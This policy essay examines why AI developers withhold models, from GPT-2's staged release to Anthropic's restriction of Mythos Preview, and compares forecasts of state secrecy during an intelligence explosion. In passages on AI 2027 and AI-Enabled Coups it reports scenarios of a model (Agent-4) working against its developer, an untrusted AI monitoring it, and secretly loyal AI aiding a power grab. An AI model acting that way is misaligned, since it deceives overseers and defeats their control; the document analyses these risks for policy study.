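In OpenAI's defence, the company gave both reasons openly, and Sutskever, its chief scientist, was candid about which mattered more. It had outside experts look for dangerous behaviour and promised to share more technical details with third parties who could advise it on what to publish. Sutskever also argued on principle that publishing everything would be a mistake if AI eventually becomes extremely powerful, and said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to plan on it.

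By 2025 several open-weight models were better than GPT-4, so publishing GPT-4's design could hardly have helped anyone do much harm. OpenAI still does not appear to have published it. Competition and legal risk explain the continued secrecy better than safety does.

### OpenAI's proposals on DeepSeek

When the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs submitted proposals that included restrictions on Chinese AI (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and warned that Beijing could force it to manipulate its models or hand over users' data. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, OpenAI proposed that the United States' closest allies ban Chinese equipment and models that violate privacy and create security risks. It also wanted relief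 from "overly burdensome" US state laws.

Internet Governance Project (2025) called OpenAI's proposals protectionism disguised as a defence of democracy and compared them to the campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. The criticism has some merit, because OpenAI was asking for stricter rules for a competitor and looser ones for itself. DeepSeek had also just shown that a cheap open-weight model could perform almost as well as OpenAI's best.

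OpenAI was right about some of the risk, because people who use DeepSeek's app send their data to a company that must obey Chinese law. But OODA Loop points out that the open models have no mechanism for sending data to Beijing, and Microsoft and Amazon host them on their own servers. A company worried only about data could have asked for a ban on only the Chinese-hosted service.

Anthropic also warned the White House about DeepSeek. Its submission focused on how readily the R1 model gave information about biological weapons, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had mostly warned about what the Chinese government might do. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek too, so it had a commercial interest in the warning, but outsiders could check its claim by testing R1's published weights.

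### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other unsupported countries. The ban applies wherever such a company operates, so a Singapore start-up majority-owned by a Chinese firm cannot buy access to Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to develop competing models.

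An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, though nobody outside Anthropic appears to have verified that estimate. The company's sales were then running at just over $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 per cent of that.

This ban is the clearest financial sacrifice among the five decisions. It did not bind Anthropic's rivals, which could take on some of the customers Anthropic turned away. The ban still had some commercial value because it made distillation harder, and it may also have earned political credit. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei cited the lost revenue as evidence of the company's commitment to national security. Any goodwill this earned did not stop the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

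Anthropic does less well on the other questions. It set no condition for ending the ban, and outsiders cannot easily check how many of the excluded customers posed any danger. The ban applies equally to a majority-owned subsidiary that makes video games and one that works for the Chinese army.

### Mythos Preview and scarce computing power

If officials were right that Anthropic was short of computing capacity in April 2026, the company gave up little by restricting Claude Mythos Preview, because it could not have sold the model widely anyway. Anthropic denied the shortage to Axios, and nobody outside the company has published figures that would show who is right.

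A shortage of computing power, if there was one, would not fully explain the decision. A company with too little capacity can raise its price until demand falls, or limit how much each customer uses. Anthropic charged its partners $125 per million output tokens and could have offered the model to the public at that price or higher. Instead, it refused most buyers at any price and gave defenders up to $100 million in credits. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it provided computing power rather than cash, but that computing power would have been especially valuable during a shortage.

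The company also raised $65 billion from investors in May, a month after announcing Mythos. A critic could say that withholding the model was excellent advertising, though a market-leading public model would also have impressed investors and would have brought in revenue.

Anthropic allowed more outside checking of its decision to restrict Mythos Preview than of its ban on Chinese-owned customers. UK AISI confirmed that the model was unusually good at simulated network attacks, and Mozilla could count the flaws it fixed. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its cyber abilities filtered. This release fits a concern about cyberattacks, although new computing capacity may also help explain the timing.

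### The five decisions compared

| Decision | Business reason to withhold anyway | Cost to the company | Outside checks | Release after the danger passed | Heavier burden on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release | Weak | Small, since it was not for sale | Four research partners | Yes | No |
| GPT-4, secret design | Strong | None apparent | Of the model's behaviour, not its design | No | No, but rivals learned less |
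| OpenAI's DeepSeek proposals | Strong | None apparent | Possible for the published weights | No end condition known | Yes |
| Anthropic's ownership ban | Some, to prevent copying | Low hundreds of millions of dollars, by its own account | None known | No end condition known | No |
| Mythos Preview, restricted access | Possible, if capacity was short | Unknown | UK AISI and partners | Partly, through Fable 5 | No, but it favoured chosen partners |

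The evidence of a security motive is strongest for GPT-2 and Anthropic's ownership ban, and weakest for the secrecy about GPT-4's design. Mythos Preview is harder to judge because the most important number, Anthropic's spare capacity in April, is not public.

### Where the government and the company both gain

The government and the developer both want to prevent copying, because a Chinese company that distils an American model narrows the national lead and takes future sales from the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the claim in a leaked 2023 Google memo that leading AI developers have "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage to stop competitors from overtaking them. If that is right, government action against copying gives developers protection from competitors that their technology doesn't provide.

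Scarce computing power can also align the interests of developers and security agencies. A developer that cannot serve everyone loses little by limiting a model to a few partners, and an agency among those partners gets faster service. The public could not tell from the restriction alone whether the reason was danger or a shortage of chips.

Government contracts are another reason for a developer to cooperate, but the direct payments are small. The Pentagon contracts of July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each. A developer with annual sales of $47 billion takes in that much in about a day and a half. The threat of exclusion matters more, because exclusion can also affect the developer's sales to every company that works for the Pentagon.

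Security reviews can also keep out new competitors. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout, the center's director of innovation policy, praised the June executive order for rejecting mandatory licences and focusing on defence. But he feared that its secret benchmarks could create a bottleneck that only the richest developers could get through. He compared the review to American encryption policy of the 1990s, which included the Clipper Chip, a proposed encryption chip that would have let the government unlock messages. He thinks such a policy can protect established firms and slow innovation long before anyone admits it.

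Stout also doubted that each new model adds enough danger to justify a review, because models seem to get gradually better at finding flaws. Mythos Preview is evidence against this view, since no earlier model had completed UK AISI's simulated attack.

Just Security argues that leading firms may prefer an informal system based on official discretion to a law, as long as they trust their access to the White House. This may explain why OpenAI welcomed the order, but relying on official discretion is risky. Ten days after Trump signed the order, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department's export controls forced the company's two newest models offline. OpenAI complied over GPT-5.6 while objecting to government gatekeeping.

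### Where secrecy costs the company money

The most obvious cost is lost sales. Suppose a developer's sales are running at $47 billion a year and a tenth of that depends on the suspended models. The developer would lose about $12.9 million a day, or about $230 million over the 18 days of the June order.

That is an upper estimate because it assumes no customer switched to another of the company's models. If four-fifths of the affected spending had moved to Claude Opus 4.8, the loss would have been about $46 million. A tenth may also be too high a share for Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. And the company could use the idle computing power for something else.

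Lost trust could cost far more. If customers who account for 1 per cent of sales left permanently because of the shutdown, the company would lose $470 million a year, twice the full estimate for the 18 days. This may be why a developer that willingly withholds a model before launch, when no customer relies on it, still fights an order to withdraw one already in use. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a growing share of the American developers' revenue comes from abroad, which makes these companies increasingly reluctant to cut off foreigners. The June order showed that the government can override that reluctance.

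A rule that bars foreign staff from a model hurts the developer in ways that don't appear in sales figures. It takes experienced people off the work, and some may leave for a competitor.

Delaying a release hurts a developer commercially because its lead over rivals is short. If the lead lasts four months, a 12-day wait like the one for GPT-5.6 uses up a tenth of it. Rivals that do not have to wait can use the delay to win customers or catch up.

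A planned share sale gives an AI developer reasons both to withhold a model and to release it. The press has reported since late 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A model described as too powerful to release may excite investors, but a company going public also has to disclose its risks, and a serious one is that an official could shut off its main product overnight. Investors can also value sales growth more easily than a model that is not on sale.

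### Telling protection from protectionism

These incentives make it hard to interpret the leading developers' support for mandatory testing. A developer that sincerely fears its models would want competitors to undergo the same tests so that it doesn't fall behind by being careful, but a developer that wants to keep out newcomers would ask for the same law.

The details of developers' proposals are more informative about their motives. A test with published criteria, paid for by the government and limited to the most capable models, would slow the leading developers without ruining a start-up. A developer that mainly wants safety has little reason to oppose such a test, while one that wants protection from competitors would prefer expensive tests that apply to everyone, or secret criteria that it helped to write.

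Independent control over early access would also help. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who can examine a model before its public release. Developers usually choose their own testers, who may worry that they will lose access if they write an unflattering report. Anthropic chose the first Mythos partners, and OpenAI chose the researchers who studied GPT-2. A board could have given the same access to a critic such as Bruce Schneier, who doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

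## Forecasts of state secrecy during an intelligence explosion

Three accounts from 2024 and 2025 describe a future in which the strongest models stay inside a company or a government project, because AI has begun to do AI research and a lead of months could decide which country dominates the others. Arguments about who should be first to test a model assume, by contrast, that its developer intends to release it. All three accounts were published before the American interventions of 2026, which offer an early test of their forecasts.

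### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He thought AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and lead to superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) by 2030. In the essay *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that American companies protected this technology no better than ordinary start-ups protect theirs, so China could steal it.

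He wanted to protect model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical ideas that make training more efficient. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. A country that kept three years of such progress to itself would need only about a thirtieth of its rival's computing power. By comparison, he estimated that American chip controls raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. The algorithmic advantage would disappear if the rival worked out the same methods independently.

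Stealing a model's weights would matter most once the model could do AI research. A country that stole such a model could run many copies of it as researchers and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. The leading country would then have no time to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of one to two years, partly so that developers could spend six months of that lead checking their systems.

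Competition discourages AI companies from adopting strong security, because a firm that slows its research by 10 per cent to improve security falls behind its rivals. If all the firms accept the delay, the country still keeps most of its progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner therefore wanted government help with data centres cut off from the internet, strict vetting of staff, and regular attempts by the NSA to break in to test the defences. He cited a security expert who thought China could probably steal the model weights even after a company's crash programme to improve security, if it made this its top priority.

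*IV. The Project* predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028 through a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies. The venture would run much like a defence contract, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. Cleared researchers and officials would know what the best models could do. The essay suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders, because Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project.

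This secrecy would end when "the initial peril has passed" and companies could sell civilian versions, as Boeing went from building bombers to airliners. Aschenbrenner did not say how to tell when the peril had passed, so the officials running the project might be the ones to judge whether secrecy was still needed.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing the idea of an AI Manhattan Project into the mainstream. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might create one without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the executive control the distribution of essential supplies and compel firms to accept defence contracts. If officials directed most of the supply of advanced chips to a single project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Mark and Scher doubted that the act could justify suppressing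 research, but allocating chips is much closer to its purpose of securing supplies.

Critics disputed that such a project was coming. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments mostly remain customers of the private firms that supply them. Nationalising an industry is expensive, and states have kept military secrets without doing so. Aschenbrenner could reply that AI, unlike electricity, could speed up its own development, but that reply works only if AI research accelerates as he expected.

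*Against Aschenbrenner* raises the different objection that Aschenbrenner's essays make the dangerous world they describe more likely. In the language of securitization, he presented AI as a threat to the nation rather than to humanity, and national threats invite military competition. This objection is a reason to distrust the word "inevitable" in a forecast that officials may read, though it doesn't show that Chinese espionage is harmless.

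### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, rejected the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI. They expected satellites to detect any large secret compound and China to sabotage it before it could succeed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at 100 times human speed, nominally matching the labour of a million people. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival state would have reason to panic, because the leader might gain overwhelming power or lose control of its AI.

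Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expected a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the other side's training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the site. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to sabotage its work. Burying the data centre would offer little protection, since construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

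"Superintelligence Strategy" compared advanced chips to enriched uranium, because governments can count chips and track where they go. It compared weights to secret knowledge about making biological weapons. The paper argued that governments should keep the weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, but that trying to protect them from theft by China would do more harm than good. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies were Chinese nationals, it said, and removing them would send that talent abroad. Aschenbrenner wanted much stronger protection, even if that meant moving research into guarded buildings.

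Under the plan, the public would use filtered models, verified professionals would get more access, and government testers would examine the safeguards. The rival superpower would know roughly what the leading projects were doing, first through spies and later through agreed inspections. The inspectors might be AI systems that read a project's code and report only whether it breaks the rules.

A dangerous project is hard for a rival state to recognise. A company can use its best model for research in the same data centres that serve its customers, and satellite images would show the same buildings either way. A rival could therefore miss an intelligence explosion or attack a harmless service. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted inspections for this reason, but a state can benefit from inspections only if it agrees to admit inspectors.

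### *AI 2027*, month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story, drawing on trends in AI progress and about 25 tabletop exercises. Daniel Kokotajlo is another former OpenAI researcher. In the story, the leading American AI company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain sells its models throughout 2026, and the secrecy begins in January 2027.

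| 2027 | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenBrain keeps its new model, Agent-2, for its own research | A small team, company leaders, a few dozen officials and Chinese spies |
| February | OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to security officials; China steals the weights; the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team | China now has a copy |
| March to April | Agent-2 helps to build Agent-3, which also stays inside | OpenBrain's inner circle |
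| May | A defence contract requires security clearances, and some foreigners and supporters of AI safety lose their jobs or are moved aside | The president and his advisers, but not Britain's testers |
| July | Competitors catch up with OpenBrain's January model, so it releases a weaker version of Agent-3 | The public sees only the weaker version |
| August | Officials wiretap OpenBrain's employees and give close allies limited access to Agent-3 | Selected allied governments |
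| September | Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company | OpenBrain's safety team and leaders |
| October | A whistleblower gives their memo to the *New York Times* | Everyone |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain cites Agent-2's dangers when it withholds the model, but it mainly wants to use it for its own research on algorithms. Agent-2 triples the speed of that research, which is worth more to the company than sales. Security and commercial interest therefore both favour secrecy, and officials have little reason to object while they are kept informed.

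In AI 2027, the secrecy around Agent-2 is meant to keep out China but fails. Chinese spies know about the model from the start, and thieves steal its weights in less than two hours, using an insider's credentials to copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of some 25 servers. British testers don't know about it because OpenBrain promised only to show them models before "deployment", which it defines as release outside the company.

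After the leak informs the public, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign allies are furious. The White House responds by strengthening its position through a joint management committee with OpenBrain, so state control continues. The story then splits into two endings, one in which development slows and people stay in control, and another in which the race continues.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were predicting these events, not recommending them. Their forecast can still influence policy. Vice President JD Vance indicated in an interview that he had read it. Readers can take it as a warning about unsafe AI or about losing to China.

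### What outsiders would no longer find

Internal deployment means using a model only inside the organisation that made it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, includes examples from before the current race. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before selling it, and its voice-copying system, Voice Engine, for over a year before making it public.

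A company has strong reasons to make a public product safe, because failures embarrass it and drive customers away. Those reasons are weaker for a tool that only its staff use. Safeguards also tend to reduce a model's abilities, and researchers already experiment with versions that never refuse a request. Stix and colleagues think companies may therefore discover dangerous behaviour in internal models only after something goes wrong. They admit that little public evidence exists about how companies run these models.

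*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that most legal duties begin only at release and that internal use has no outside audience, whereas companies often fix faults that users make public. After Claude Fable 5 launched, for example, Amazon's researchers found a bypass, and Anthropic then introduced a new filter.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that government and independent testers may be unable to establish whether a model is safe, and that the developer does not have to follow their advice. Access before release is therefore less useful than it sounds if the developer decides what the testers can check.

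In an intelligence explosion, a developer would also replace a model before outside testers could report on it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research on algorithms is moving ten times faster than normal by June 2027. If outside testers took 30 days to test a model, the longest period of early access in the American executive order of June 2026, OpenBrain would make 300 days of ordinary algorithmic progress in the meantime. By September the multiplier is 50, so OpenBrain would make about four years of ordinary progress during a 30-day test.

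In "AI 2027", OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to supervise Agent-4, although its researchers have never established that Agent-3 is honest with them. People need several days to check what Agent-4 does in one. When the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, its leaders hesitate because DeepCent, a competitor, is only two months behind. A slower intelligence explosion would leave more time for checking, and Kokotajlo and colleagues thought events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than in their scenario.

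Outsiders can scrutinise a model without its public release. Stix and colleagues want companies to test for deceptive behaviour before they use a model internally, and to give selected government agencies a written account of its capabilities. They reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. The loophole that keeps the British uninformed in *AI 2027* may therefore be fairly easy to close, at least in principle.

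### The few people with access

Besides the risks from AI systems themselves, Stix and colleagues worry that a company whose hidden models keep improving could gain enough power to threaten democratic government before anyone outside the company noticed.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could help someone seize power. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems could do much of their work instead. The danger is greatest when only a small group can use the best systems, or when the systems are secretly loyal to one person. This danger applies to a president as much as to a company's chief executive.

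Aschenbrenner warned that the head of a private AI company might be able to overthrow the government without needing his employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. He concluded that the state should be in charge, because courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. But an army that relies on AI needs fewer people who could refuse an order, so a government project might weaken one of the checks he was counting on.

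Giving several agencies, congressional committees and independent auditors access to the strongest models would make the models harder to abuse. It would also increase the number of people who could leak or sell the secrets, which is why those most worried about China prefer to limit access to a small group.

### Does release speed up the race?

The best argument for keeping models internal is that releasing them speeds up the race between developers. Rivals see what is possible, copy some of it through distillation, and find it easier to raise money. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might stop releasing their best systems to "cool" the race. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the release of even a weakened Agent-3 leads investors to put billions of dollars into AI start-ups.

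Hiding a model calms a rival only if the rival doesn't know the model exists. In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent keeps racing because its spies report what OpenBrain has. A government with poorer spies might overestimate what its rival has. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that even a rumour of a fortified data centre could alarm the other side.

A short restriction on an ordinary model gains little time, but withholding a model that speeds up AI research could put rivals further behind every month. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for these models, whose faults could also spread to the successors they help develop. A developer could reduce that risk without giving up secrecy by pausing to let outsiders examine the model, but a company that withholds a model to beat its rivals has little reason to pause.

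### The forecasts after the events of 2026

| Forecast | Expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer withholds its best model (*AI 2027*) | January 2027 | Earlier: Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, then sold a filtered successor in June |
| Officials become involved in the leading company's security (*AI 2027*) | February 2027 | Different: Commerce used an export order, and a federal review began |
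| China steals a leading model's weights (*AI 2027*) | February 2027 | No public case |
| AI staff need security clearances (*AI 2027*) | May 2027 | No general requirement known |
| British testers miss new models (*AI 2027*) | By May 2027 | Partly: Washington reportedly asked developers in September to make them wait |
| China merges its developers' research (*AI 2027*) | From mid-2026 | No public sign: its companies compete and publish weights |
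| Open models trail by a couple of years (Aschenbrenner) | As AGI approaches | Recent estimates put the lag at 4 to 8 months |
| A US government project builds AGI (Aschenbrenner) | 2027 or 2028 | None announced: there is a task force and a voluntary accord |

The biggest difference from the forecasts so far is that the public can still buy very strong models, such as GPT-6.2. Sales help explain this, because a developer would need to gain a great deal from internal use before giving up that revenue. *AI 2027* forecast 2026 revenue of $35 billion for its leading company, whereas Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's sales were already running at more than $65 billion a year.

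Developers mostly withheld cyber abilities rather than whole models, and gave verified professionals more access to those abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to check customers' identities came closest to this arrangement. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that a demonstration of hacking might alarm Washington, but officials responded with letters, requests and an unpublished review framework instead of setting up their own laboratory.

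He also predicted that key American methods would leak to China between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The short lag of Chinese models may mean he was right, but distillation and independent research would also produce a short lag. He expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so he could treat the short lag as evidence of theft. A critic could instead conclude that the secrets would never have given them such a large lead.

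No public evidence shows the United States and China sabotaging each other's AI projects. Their new channel for warning each other about AI incidents and their shared concern about criminals and terrorists fit the cooperative part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Neither government appears to have agreed to let the other inspect its data centres.

The automation of AI research, which leads to the secrecy in *AI 2027*, is harder to measure. Stix and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI might write essentially all code within a year. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. That is close to the prediction, but it does not measure how much faster the company's research goes, because a company that automates most of its programming may still have to wait for experiments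 to finish.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when *AI 2027* was published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they had already pushed back their model's median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms a company's best programmer, to a year and a half later. Lifland's median at publication was 2030, three years later than in *AI 2027*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, close to the rate *AI 2027* started from. If Lifland's date is right, governments began restricting models about four years before the arrival of the technology that was expected to prompt the restrictions.
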